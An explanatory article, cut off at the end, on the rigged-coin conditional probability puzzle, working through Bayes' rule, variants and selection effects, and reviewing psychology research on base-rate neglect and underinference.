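# Why people who can do the arithmetic misjudge rigged-coin problems

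## The rigged-coin puzzle and its exact answer

The rigged-coin puzzle is an exercise in conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. In its standard form, a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which one has heads on both sides and the other 999 are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times without inspecting it, and gets ten heads. How likely is it that the coin is the double-headed one?

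The exact answer is 1,024/2,023, or about 50.6%, so even after ten heads in a row, the coin is almost as likely to be fair as rigged. First guesses are often far off, either near certainty or near one in a thousand.

The puzzle appears mostly in teaching and in job interviews. *Bayesian models of inductive learning*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists by Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp, uses the same numbers to show how to compare two hypotheses. Interview Query's *Jars and Coins* lists the puzzle among hard probability questions for job candidates, and *The Puzzle* (2025) works through it for people preparing for quantitative interviews. Google may have asked it too, but the evidence is thin. Glassdoor's *Google Interview Question* mentions only a Bayes problem about jars and coins, and one person who replied had to guess at the wording.

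### The calculation

The coin is either double-headed or fair. Before anyone tosses it, the probability that it is double-headed is 1 in 1,000, because one of the 1,000 coins in the bag is double-headed and the draw is random. This probability is called the prior, or base rate.

Each hypothesis about the coin gives the evidence, ten heads in ten tosses, a different probability. If the coin is double-headed, ten heads are certain, so the probability is 1. If the coin is fair, each toss has a one-half chance of heads and the tosses do not affect one another, so the probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Statisticians call each of these numbers a likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The term is easy to misread because "likelihood" and "probability" mean the same thing in ordinary English.

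The puzzle asks for the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. A posterior can differ greatly from a likelihood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of the people aged 75 or older died.

Bayes' rule is the formula that leads from the prior and the likelihoods to the posterior. With the vertical bar read as "given", it runs:

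P(double-headed | ten heads) = P(double-headed) × P(ten heads | double-headed) ÷ P(ten heads)

The top line is 1/1,000 × 1, or 0.001. The bottom line is the total probability of getting ten heads, which can happen in two ways. The person might draw the double-headed coin and get ten heads, which has probability 0.001, or draw a fair coin and get ten heads by luck, which has probability 999/1,000 × 1/1,024, or about 0.000976. Together these make about 0.001976, so roughly one attempt in 506 ends in ten heads. Dividing 0.001 by 0.001976 gives about 0.506. Multiplying the top and bottom by 1,024,000 gives the exact answer, 1,024/(1,024 + 999) = 1,024/2,023.

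The two probabilities, 0.001 and 0.000976, explain the answer because they are nearly equal. Drawing the one rigged coin out of a thousand would be unlikely, and so would getting ten heads from a fair coin. One of the two has happened, and we can't tell which from the tosses alone.

A shorter route to the same answer uses odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance of winning, to borrow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration. In the bag the prior odds on the double-headed coin are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 1 ÷ (1/1,024), or 1,024. To update, multiply:

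posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 999) × 1,024 = 1,024 : 999

Odds of 1,024 to 999 equal a probability of 1,024/2,023. Working in odds avoids calculating the overall probability of ten heads, the only fiddly step in the first derivation. It also separates the two quantities that must be combined to get the answer, the odds of 1 to 999 from the bag and the factor of 1,024 from the tosses.

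### How the answer changes with the number of heads

Ten is a special number of tosses for this bag. With fewer heads or more, the same multiplication gives quite different answers.

| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio | Odds, double-headed to fair | Probability of double-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 : 999 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 128 : 999 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% |
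| 13 | 8,192 | 8,192 : 999 | 89.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32,768 : 999 | 97.0% |

Every head is twice as probable from the double-headed coin as from a fair one, so every head doubles the odds that the coin is double-headed. The probability, however, barely rises over the first several tosses, then climbs from 11% after the seventh head to 89% after the thirteenth. Because of this uneven rise, people can easily mistake the later heads for stronger evidence than the early ones.

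The steepness comes from turning odds into percentages. While the odds are long, each head roughly doubles the probability, but it stays small: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1%. Near the middle, doubling the odds changes the probability much more, and the tenth head alone raises it from 34% to 51%. After that, the probability can't double again without exceeding 100%, and each further head cuts the remaining doubt roughly in half.

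On a logarithmic scale, the odds rise in equal steps instead of ever steeper ones. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form for judging how strong a piece of evidence is, because multiplication becomes addition and each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. In base-2 logarithms, the prior odds of 1 to 999 are about −9.96, and each head doubles the odds, which adds exactly 1. Ten heads bring the total to about +0.04, slightly above even. The standard puzzle comes out nearly even only because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024 and the bag happens to hold 1,000 coins.

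The same reasoning can run in reverse, from a person's suspicion back to their prior. Most people who toss an ordinary coin have no stated base rate for trick coins. Griffiths and colleagues point out that five heads in a row look like a mere coincidence, whereas ten begin to arouse suspicion. Suppose people become suspicious when the odds reach about even, and that this takes somewhere between ten and twenty heads. Their prior odds on a trick coin must then be between about one in a thousand and one in a million. This is a neat way to measure a belief that nobody could report directly, but it assumes that people's suspicions follow Bayes' rule at least roughly, which the arithmetic alone can't establish.

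### The next toss

Interviewers often also ask how likely it is, after the ten heads, that the next toss of the same coin is heads.

The coin is double-headed with probability 0.506, in which case heads is certain. It is fair with probability 0.494, in which case heads has a one-half chance. Weighting each case by its probability gives

0.506 × 1 + 0.494 × 0.5 = 0.753

or 3,047/4,046 exactly. A forecast of this kind, made from the updated probabilities, has the name "posterior predictive probability" in MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014). One contributor on Glassdoor got the same 0.753 and remarked that it falls roughly halfway between the chances for the two sorts of coin, which is what one should expect when the two are almost equally likely.

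The weights for the eleventh toss must take the first ten tosses into account. An easy mistake is to use the weights from before the tosses, 1/1,000 and 999/1,000, which give 1,001/2,000, barely more than a half. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the answer for the first toss.

The 75% figure is the probability of heads for someone who doesn't know which coin is on the table. No coin in the bag lands heads 75% of the time, and the eleventh toss will change the figure. Heads will double the odds of the double-headed coin again, raising its probability to 67%, while tails will reduce that probability to zero.

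A single tail reduces the probability that the coin is double-headed to 0, however many heads came before it. A double-headed coin cannot land tails, so the likelihood of a tail under that hypothesis is 0, and multiplying any odds by 0 gives 0. Even after a thousand heads, one tail would make it certain that the coin is fair, and the chance of heads on the next toss would be exactly one half. For the same reason, the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, tails gets infinite odds in favour of the fair coin in the tutorial by Griffiths and colleagues.

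A single tail rules out the rigged coin only because that coin always lands heads. In the comments under *How to compute the probability you are flipping a trick coin*, a forum post on the same problem, one reader asked about a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. If the rigged coin were like that, each head would multiply the odds of holding it by only 1.5, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.5. Ten heads would multiply the odds by about 58, giving a probability of about 5%, and a tail would only halve them. The standard puzzle is easy to calculate partly because it has just two kinds of coin and one of them always lands heads.

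### A bigger bag

If the bag instead holds 10,000 coins, one of them double-headed, and the tosses are the same, the prior odds become 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is still 1,024, since it depends only on the coin and the tosses. The posterior odds are therefore 1,024 to 9,999, and the probability that the coin is double-headed is 1,024/11,023, or about 9.3%, compared with about 50% in the earlier case.

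The mathematician Daniel Litt posted this version as a poll on the social network X, asking whether the coin was probably fair, probably rigged, or equally likely to be either. Kjellerstrand's *One rigged coin in Racket.Gamble* uses a short program to solve it for longer runs. After thirteen heads the rigged coin is still the less likely one, at 45%, and the fourteenth takes it to 62%. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is rigged, so a bag ten times as large takes only between three and four extra heads to overcome.

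*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), a collection compiled to test language models, includes a stranger version of the puzzle. The host of a game again has 10,000 coins, one of which always lands heads. The host takes nine at random, tosses each ten times, and gets heads every time. What is the chance that the rigged coin is among the nine?

The probability that the rigged coin is among the nine is about 48%, even though ninety heads in a row sounds like overwhelming proof and fair coins would produce it only about once in 10²⁷ attempts. Before the tosses, the chance that the rigged coin is among the nine is 9 in 10,000, which makes odds of 9 to 9,991. If it is among them, the other eight coins are fair and have to produce eighty heads by luck. If it isn't, nine fair coins have to produce ninety. Eighty heads are 2¹⁰ times as probable as ninety,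 so the likelihood ratio is 1,024, the same as for a single coin. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9,216 to 9,991.

Eighty of the ninety heads therefore don't help decide between the hypotheses, because they are equally improbable under both. Evidence favors one hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the other, however improbable it is under both.

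### When someone picks the coin for its heads

In the variants so far, someone draws a coin and then tosses it. Suppose instead that someone tosses all 1,000 coins in the bag ten times each, sets aside those that showed only heads, and picks one of these at random. This coin comes from the same bag and has the same record of ten heads, but the probability that it is the double-headed one is now about 64%.

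The pile always contains the double-headed coin and X fair coins, where X varies from one occasion to the next. For a given X, the chance of picking the double-headed coin is 1/(X + 1). The answer is the average of this fraction over the possible values of X.

Each of the 999 fair coins gets into the pile with probability 1/1,024, independently of the rest, so X follows what statisticians call a binomial distribution. McMaster University's *Tutorial 7 Solutions* (2016), notes for a statistics course, proves the formula for this average. With n fair coins, each having probability p of showing only heads,

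average of 1/(X + 1) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹] ÷ [(n + 1)p]

The proof uses the fact that the number of ways to choose k coins from n, divided by k + 1, equals the number of ways to choose k + 1 coins from n + 1, divided by n + 1. Substituting this reduces the sum to the probability that at least one of n + 1 coins succeeds, divided by (n + 1)p. With n = 999 and p = 1/1,024, this is (1 − 0.3764) ÷ 0.9766, or 0.639.

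This differs from 51% because the standard puzzle is more likely to arise when more coins in the bag have come up all heads. The standard puzzle doesn't change if someone tosses all 1,000 coins ten times each beforehand, then draws one at random from the entire bag and looks at its record. The puzzle arises only if that record is ten heads, so a bag in which one fair coin has matched the double-headed coin's record is twice as likely to produce it as a bag in which none has, and a bag with two such coins is three times as likely.

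About 38% of the time, the double-headed coin is the only one in the bag to land ten heads, so any ten-heads coin chosen must be the double-headed one. But these cases make up only 19% of the random draws from the whole bag that turn up ten heads, because bags with more ten-heads coins produce more such draws. Picking from the pile of ten-heads coins yields exactly one coin per bag, so these cases make up the full 38% of picks.

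The same McMaster University notes contain a more everyday example of this effect. Three buses carry 36, 40 and 44 students, an average of 40. If you pick a student at random, the expected number on that student's bus is about 40.3, because fuller buses have more students to pick. Drawing a coin at random favours crowded bags in the same way.

A presenter who knows which coin is which could always hand over a fair coin from the pile if there is one. The recipient would then get the double-headed coin only when it was alone in the pile, about 38% of the time. A presenter with the opposite preference would hand over the double-headed coin every time. In each case the recipient sees a coin that landed heads ten times, but the right answer might be 38%, 51%, 64% or 100%, depending on how the coin was selected.

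Bar-Hillel and Falk, in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), studied puzzles in which the solver learns that at least one of a pair has some property. They argued that a proper model must include the procedure that produced the information as well as the information itself. The classic example is the two-child puzzle, which asks how likely it is that a mother of two has two boys, given that she has at least one. *In All Probability*, a chapter of a puzzle book, gives different answers depending on how the solver learns about the boy. The chance is 1/3 if the solver learns from a prenatal test that always detects a male twin, but 1/2 if the solver runs into the mother buying boys' clothes, because a mother of two boys is more likely to be buying them than a mother of one. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) also finds that the usual answers depend on an unstated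 assumption about how the solver got the information.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern give a general explanation of the error. Solvers update on the fact they have learned but ignore the rules by which they came to learn it. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant hoping for a car picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. A contestant who updates only on "the car is not behind door 3" will think doors 1 and 2 are equally likely to hide the car. But if the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, and if it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door 2 or door 3. Assuming the host chooses at random in that case, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of switching.

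Grünwald and Halpern add that including the rules isn't always possible, since a person often doesn't know what else the informant might have said. The standard coin puzzle avoids this problem by giving the full procedure: one coin is drawn at random and tossed ten times, whatever the results.

### Setting up, calculating and judging

A person who answers such puzzles well may be good at any of three things. The first is setting the problem up, which means seeing that each hypothesis has a prior and a likelihood, finding them in the story, and noticing how the coin was chosen. The second is multiplying and dividing correctly once the numbers are in place. The third is having a sound sense of the answer before calculating, for instance that a thousand coins and ten heads roughly cancel.

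People can have one of these and lack another. The solver who gave 1,001/2,000 for the eleventh toss had no trouble with fractions but had set up the wrong problem. Quanta Magazine's *Perplexing the Web, One Probability Puzzle at a Time* (2024), an interview with Litt, has a clearer example. Litt asked who is more likely to finish ahead after 100 tosses of a fair coin if Alice gets a point for every two heads in a row and Bob gets a point for every head followed by a tail. The interviewer correctly worked out that the two have the same average score, but wrongly concluded that they must win equally often. Bob wins more often because Alice's points come in bunches, so her wins tend to be lopsided, with many points she didn't need. Litt estimated that perhaps 10% of respondents got it right.

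Intuition can fail just as badly when the setup changes in a way that looks harmless. In another of Litt's puzzles, an urn holds 100 balls, each red or green, and the number of red ones was chosen by drawing a number from 0 to 100 out of a hat. The first ball drawn is red. The second is then red with probability 2/3, because drawing a red ball makes it more likely that the urn holds many of them. About 22% of the tens of thousands who voted chose red. If someone had instead tossed a coin for the colour of each ball, the first ball would give no information about the second, and the two colours would be equally likely. Litt told Quanta Magazine that an intuition that works for both urns has to be very sensitive to the setup.

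Psychologists who study such errors often distinguish fast, effortless judgment (System 1) from slow, effortful reasoning (System 2). People rely mainly on System 1 when they judge the answer without calculating, and on System 2 when they calculate it. Setting up the problem is harder to classify, because an experienced solver may recognise its form at a glance while a beginner has to work it out.

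Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match the frequency of the events over many cases. Suppose someone played the standard puzzle many times and, whenever ten heads came up, gave the probability that the coin was double-headed. In the long run, just over half of those coins would be double-headed, so a person who said "51%" each time would be well calibrated, while a person who said "99.9%" would be badly calibrated.

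## Giving the base rate too little weight

Someone who says that the coin is almost certainly double-headed has considered the ten heads but given too little weight, or none, to the 999 fair coins in the bag. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires. In the most famous experiments, people seemed to ignore the prior almost completely, but later measurements suggest that people more often underweight it than ignore it.

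### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, ran the experiment that made the error famous. They told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals, all engineers or lawyers, and had written a short description of each. One group of 85 people heard that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 heard the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Participants could earn a bonus if their estimates were close to those of an expert panel.

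One description was of Jack, a married man of 45 with four children. Jack was "generally conservative, careful, and ambitious", took no interest in politics, and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows the correct probability that Jack is an engineer, because nobody knows how much better such a description fits engineers than lawyers. But Kahneman and Tversky could still work out how far apart the two groups' answers should be. Suppose the description is R times as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer. The posterior odds that Jack is an engineer are then 70/30 × R in the group with 70 engineers and 30/70 × R in the group with 30. Dividing one by the other removes R:

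(70/30 × R) ÷ (30/70 × R) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

So the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the group with more engineers, however informative the description is. If R were 2, the right answers would be 82% and 46%.

Averaged over the five descriptions, the actual answers were 55% in the group with 70 engineers and 50% in the group with 30, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high in the first group. The difference was too large to put down to chance, so participants did use the base rate, but very little.

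The participants had understood the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man from the sample without describing him, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on their group. The researchers also wrote a deliberately useless description of Dick, a 30-year-old who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues, which could be true of either profession. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, so the right answers were still 70% and 30%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. Worthless evidence seems to have led people to drop a base rate that they would have used if they had been told nothing about him.

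The result for Dick has been less reliable than the result for Jack. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews later experiments that used useless descriptions like Dick's. Some repeated the original finding, but in several others people went back to the base rate. Researchers have replicated the neglect many times with informative descriptions like Jack's, though participants often use the base rate more than Kahneman and Tversky's did.

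### The cab problem

The other classic experiment, the cab problem, is also by Kahneman and Tversky, and it gives a number for the evidence as well as for the prior. A city has two cab companies, Blue with 85% of the cabs and Green with 15%. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was Green. In tests in similar light, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Green?

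The prior odds on Green are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 60 to 85, a 41% probability that the cab was Green, so it was more likely Blue despite the witness. As in the bag of coins, the evidence favours a hypothesis that was improbable to begin with.

Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, built a long series of experiments around the cab problem. Bar-Hillel's 1977 report of the same title gives the details. Of 52 respondents, 36% answered 80%, the witness's accuracy, which was also the median answer. Only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, add that roughly 5% answered close to 15%, as someone would if they ignored the witness.

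The witness correctly identifies 80% of the cabs of each colour, but the chance that a particular report is right also depends on how common each colour is. Of 100 typical cabs from the city, the witness will call 12 of the 15 Green cabs Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. A report of "Green" is therefore right only 12 times in 29, while a report of "Blue" is right about 96% of the time. Someone who answers 80% may be mistaking the chance that a Green cab is called Green for the chance that a cab called Green is Green (the inverse fallacy), without ever having weighed up the prior.

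The result held across many versions of the problem. Researchers gave about 350 people variants that presented the witness's evidence before the base rate, swapped the colours, changed the percentages, or replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". According to Bar-Hillel, the median and the most common answer still followed the witness each time. Benjamin reports that other researchers got the same basic result when only 1% of the cabs were Green.

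### Putting a weight on the prior

Percentages of people who ignore the prior say little about those who use it but not enough. Since the economist David Grether's experiments, published in 1980, researchers have mostly measured partial neglect with a version of Bayes' rule that has two adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The weight a applies to the prior and b to the evidence. If both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form. If a is 0, the prior has no effect. If a is between 0 and 1, the person behaves as if the prior odds were closer to even than they are, whichever hypothesis those odds favour. If b is below 1, the person responds too weakly to the evidence, which is a different error called underinference.

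Without logarithms, the weights become powers: posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ. Take the standard puzzle with a = 0.5 and b = 1. Raising the prior odds to the power of one half means taking the square root, which turns 1 to 999 into about 1 to 31.6. The ten heads then multiply these odds by the full 1,024, giving about 32 to 1, or 97%. This person has used the base rate, and has still ended up almost certain that the coin is rigged. Other weights on the prior, with b kept at 1, give these answers:

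| Weight on the prior (a) | Odds, double-headed to fair | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 : 1 | 50.6% |
| 0.9 | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 16 : 1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 32 : 1 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 46 : 1 | 98% |
| 0 | 1,024 : 1 | 99.9% |

Even slight neglect of the base rate makes a big difference here because the prior is so extreme. In base-2 logarithms the prior odds are about −9.96, so reducing the prior's weight, *a*, from 1 to 0.9 raises the total by almost exactly 1, as much as one extra head would. Someone who makes this error after ten heads will give almost the same answer as a perfect reasoner would after eleven.

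The formula also gives an estimate of a from Kahneman and Tversky's result. The two groups read the same descriptions, so only the prior should make their answers differ, and their odds should differ by a factor of 5.44ᵃ. The actual factor was 1.2, which implies that a was roughly 0.12.

How often a person applies the discount also matters. In the model that Benjamin and colleagues analyse, each time new evidence arrives, people discount everything they already believe, including what they learned from earlier evidence. Suppose someone with a = 0.5 updates after each toss instead of taking the ten heads together. After the third head, this person will already think the rigged coin more likely than not, when its true probability is still under 1%. After ten heads the answer will be about 80%, lower than the 97% from a single update. Further heads will never push it past 80%, because by then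 the discount roughly halves the odds before each new head doubles them. Neglecting the prior can therefore make people too confident early in a run and not confident enough later.

### What experiments have measured

To estimate the weights, researchers need problems that state both the prior and the strength of the evidence. Usually, an experimenter draws coloured chips or balls from one of two containers with known contents, and participants judge which container they came from. Benjamin pooled the results of such experiments and estimated the weight on the prior at 0.60. In those that paid participants for accuracy, it was only 0.43. Lack of effort evidently does not fully explain the neglect, but payment did not necessarily make people worse, since these were different experiments.

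Kong, Wang and Wang (2024) collected answers to a much wider range of problems in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, a study of how best to combine experts' forecasts. Participants saw two boxes of red and blue balls and learned the prior probability that a ball would be drawn from the left box. They then learned the colour of the drawn ball and judged how likely it was to have come from that box. The prior and the share of red balls in each box varied from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, making 729 combinations. Each of the 291 participants answered 60 questions.

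The average weight on the prior was 0.45, which shows the direction in which people err but is a poor guide to any one person's answer. Individual weights clustered around 0, 0.6 and 1, and single answers varied even more. Excluding problems with even priors, where neglect makes no difference, about 12% of answers were exactly Bayesian and 5% ignored the prior entirely. Another 25% fell between these two values, as partial neglect would predict, but 57% fell outside that range. About 19% of all answers repeated the prior, as if no ball had been drawn.

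A coin experiment that Griffin and Tversky published in 1992 comes closer to the standard puzzle. Participants had to judge whether a spun coin was a kind that lands heads 60% of the time or a kind that does so 40% of the time. The researchers varied the prior and the number of heads in ten spins. When the prior probability of the heads-biased coin was 90%, five heads and five tails favoured neither coin, so the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. Six heads should have raised the probability to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. People became less sure of a hypothesis after seeing evidence in its favour, which is hard to explain unless seeing evidence led them to discount the prior. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the weight on the prior implied by each median answer where the prior was not 50%. All but one of the 20 values lay between 0 and 1.

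Estimates of the weight people give the prior can easily go wrong if the analyst assumes that b, the weight on the evidence, is 1. Griffin and Tversky's participants gave too little weight to both the prior and the spins. When the prior was 67% and eight spins out of ten were heads, their median answer was 83% instead of the correct 96%. Assuming that b is 1 gives a weight on the prior of −1.27, as if people took a prior in favour of the heads-biased coin as a reason to doubt it. Allowing for the weak response to the spins changes the estimate to 0.24. Kong and colleagues assumed that b is 1, but this should matter less for their average, because they combined every prior with every pair of boxes and both colours of ball, so the evidence supported the prior about as often as it opposed it.

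In the standard puzzle, neglect of the prior and underinference push the answer in opposite directions. Someone with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 would answer 50.3%, which is almost exactly right. The prior and the evidence nearly cancel, so halving the weight on both barely changes the answer. A correct answer to this puzzle therefore does little to show that a person has weighed both properly.

The weight people give the prior may also depend on how well they know it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) adapted the cab problem by showing participants a grid of 100 black and white squares, whose proportions gave the prior. Participants put less weight on the prior when the grid appeared for a quarter of a second than when they had up to 30 seconds to count the squares. All of them did the quick version first, so practice may have contributed. If the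 effect is real, stating the prior outright, as the coin puzzle does, ought to lead people to give it more weight.

### Why people discount the prior

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. Jack resembles an engineer just as much whether the sample has 30 engineers or 70, so people who judge by resemblance leave out the base rate.

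Another experiment in their 1973 paper supports this directly. They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable man with a taste for science fiction, and asked them to rank nine subjects by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A second group ranked the subjects by how similar Tom was to their typical students, and a third estimated how many students each subject had. The rankings by likelihood matched the rankings by similarity almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, while their correlation with the estimated numbers of students was −0.65. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students. The psychology students also had little trust in the sketch, since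 they expected first guesses from the sort of personality test behind it to be right only 23% of the time.

Representativeness explains the cab problem less well, because a witness's report does not resemble a Green cab the way Jack resembles an engineer. Bar-Hillel made the same objection to a proposal by Nisbett, Borgida and others that people neglect dull statistics in favor of vivid, concrete information. In the cab problem both pieces of information are plain percentages, and people still neglect one of them.

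Bar-Hillel argued instead that people leave out the base rate because it seems irrelevant. On this account, they let the information that seems most relevant decide the answer, and combine two items only when both seem equally relevant. Information about the particular case seems more relevant than information about a whole population, and a statistic seems more relevant if it suggests a cause. The proportion of each color among the city's cabs does not seem to have caused the accident. Tversky and Kahneman tested a version of the problem in which Blue cabs were instead responsible for 85% of the city's cab accidents, which suggests that their drivers are careless. Far fewer people neglected the base rate in this version.

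Bar-Hillel tested the idea by making the base rate more relevant in some problems and the evidence less relevant in others, while keeping the numbers from the cab problem. In one story, a pumping station has two motors, and motor B has caused 15% of past breakdowns. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates that B caused the latest one. The base rate here describes the history of a particular motor, and the median answer among 39 people was 40%, close to the correct 41%. In another, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median among 35 people was 48%.

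These medians make the fit look better than it was. Answers varied widely, and no single answer came from a majority of people. Across all seven stories of these two kinds, the median was 60%, but the most common answer was still 80%. Bar-Hillel also never asked participants to rate relevance and offered no general theory of what makes information relevant, so it is hard to predict from this account how people will treat a new problem. Lyon and Slovic provide better direct evidence. They asked people which information in the cab problem mattered, and half chose the statement that only the witness mattered, even though another option spelled out the correct argument for using both the witness and the base rate.

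The relevance account would predict that people neglect the base rate in the coin puzzle, because the ten heads came from the coin on the table, while the 1 in 1,000 describes the whole bag. But that coin was drawn from the bag, and someone who pictures the draw may see the base rate as relevant.

Benjamin discusses another possible explanation, that people dislike stating probabilities close to 0 or 100%. This would look like base-rate neglect whenever an extreme prior made the correct answer extreme. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of Griffin and Tversky's problems had the same correct answer but different priors, and participants answered them differently. It also couldn't lead anyone to say 99% in the standard puzzle, where the correct answer is close to 50%.

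### Objections, and whether they apply to coins

In an influential 1996 critique of the claim that people routinely ignore base rates, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler concluded that people almost always use them to some degree, and that how much depends on how researchers present the problem and ask for the answer. Benjamin and colleagues accept this conclusion, which counts heavily against the idea that a is usually 0 but is consistent with the more modest claim that a is usually below 1. The pooled estimate of 0.60 supports that claim.

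A later experiment with Jack's description shows how much presentation can matter. Krosnick, Li and Lehman (1990) found that when people read the base rate before the description, their average answer was 53% whether there were 30 engineers or 70. When they read the description first, the averages were 39% and 57%. Grether's formula gives the base rate a weight of 0 when it came first and about 0.43 when it came second. This part of Koehler's critique applies to coins as much as to cabs, so nobody can assume that a weight measured in one experiment holds for the coin puzzle.

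Critics can also object that the lawyer–engineer problem doesn't specify how strongly Jack's description favors engineers. One participant may think it fits engineers ten times better than lawyers, and another only slightly better, so no single answer can be called wrong. Kahneman and Tversky's comparison between groups answers this objection, provided that both groups read the description the same way and believed it was drawn at random. A participant who suspected the researchers of picking typical engineers would have had good reason to ignore the base rate.

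This objection fails for the standard coin puzzle because the puzzle specifies the prior and the strength of the evidence, and states that the draw is random. It leaves less room for interpretation than the cab problem, where a careful reader might wonder whether the two companies' cabs are equally likely to be out at night in that part of town. Someone who accepts the coin puzzle as stated and answers 97% has made a mistake, and can't defend the answer as a different reading of the evidence.

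A more serious worry is that the classic demonstrations use a narrow range of problems. Most pair a low base rate with evidence pointing the other way, so a general habit of overestimating would look the same as neglect. As Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights*, Stengård, Juslin, Hahn and van den Berg (2022) therefore tested base-rate neglect across a much wider range. The experiments with boxes and spun coins partly answer this worry because they include high priors. With a prior of 90%, Griffin and Tversky's participants gave estimates that were too low, as neglect predicts.

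Shavit argues that people can neglect two base rates. One is the prior, and the other is how often the evidence itself occurs, which in the coin puzzle is the 1-in-506 chance of getting ten heads from a randomly drawn coin. Someone might give the prior its full weight and still fail to divide by this number correctly. Grether's formula cannot detect this error because it uses odds, in which the number cancels out. Shavit describes an experiment that could measure the two kinds of neglect separately, but the prediction that people will show one without the other is still untested.

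Even the broader experiments used much less extreme numbers than the standard puzzle. In Kong and colleagues' study, the most extreme prior was 10% and the strongest evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9, while the coin puzzle has a prior of 0.1% and a ratio of 1,024. Kahneman and Tversky expected very extreme priors to have some effect even when people had a clear stereotype to go by. If they were right, someone who neglects the 15% of Green cabs might still take into account that only one coin in a thousand is rigged.

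## Giving a run of heads too little weight

A solver can take full account of the 999 fair coins and still go wrong by giving the ten heads too little weight. Someone who puts the chance of the double-headed coin at 3% after ten heads has raised their estimate, but only as far as five heads would justify. This error is called underinference, or conservatism, and it corresponds to a weight below 1 on the evidence in the weighted version of Bayes' rule. In the standard puzzle, each 0.1 taken off that weight has the same effect as removing one of the ten heads, so a weight of 0.9 gives an answer of 34%, 0.8 gives 20%, and 0.5 gives 3%.

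### Bags of poker chips

The psychologist Ward Edwards made the error well known in the 1960s. In the main example from his 1968 chapter *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

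People typically answer somewhere between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is about 97%. The prior odds are even. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as probable from the other, so each blue chip cancels one red chip. That leaves four red chips:

posterior odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1, or 96.7%

A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, so people who give that answer after a surplus of four red chips are using a quarter of the evidence. Those who answer 80% are using about two-fifths of it.

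Phillips and Edwards reported conservatism of this kind in 1966, in an experiment that showed people many sequences of chips, and a large literature followed. Benjamin's review of that literature includes 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers in which people used similar evidence to decide between two possibilities. Benjamin concludes that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias", and that it gets more severe as each piece of evidence gets stronger. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, that researchers had hardly studied how people respond to a single piece of weak evidence. Whenever participants in the 21 papers saw just one chip or ball, its colour had at least a 60% chance of pointing to the right container.

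### What people expect from a fair coin

Ten heads in a row count against the fair coin only because a fair coin rarely produces them. Someone who overestimates how often a fair coin does so has reason to give the run less weight, so this mistake is one possible cause of underinference.

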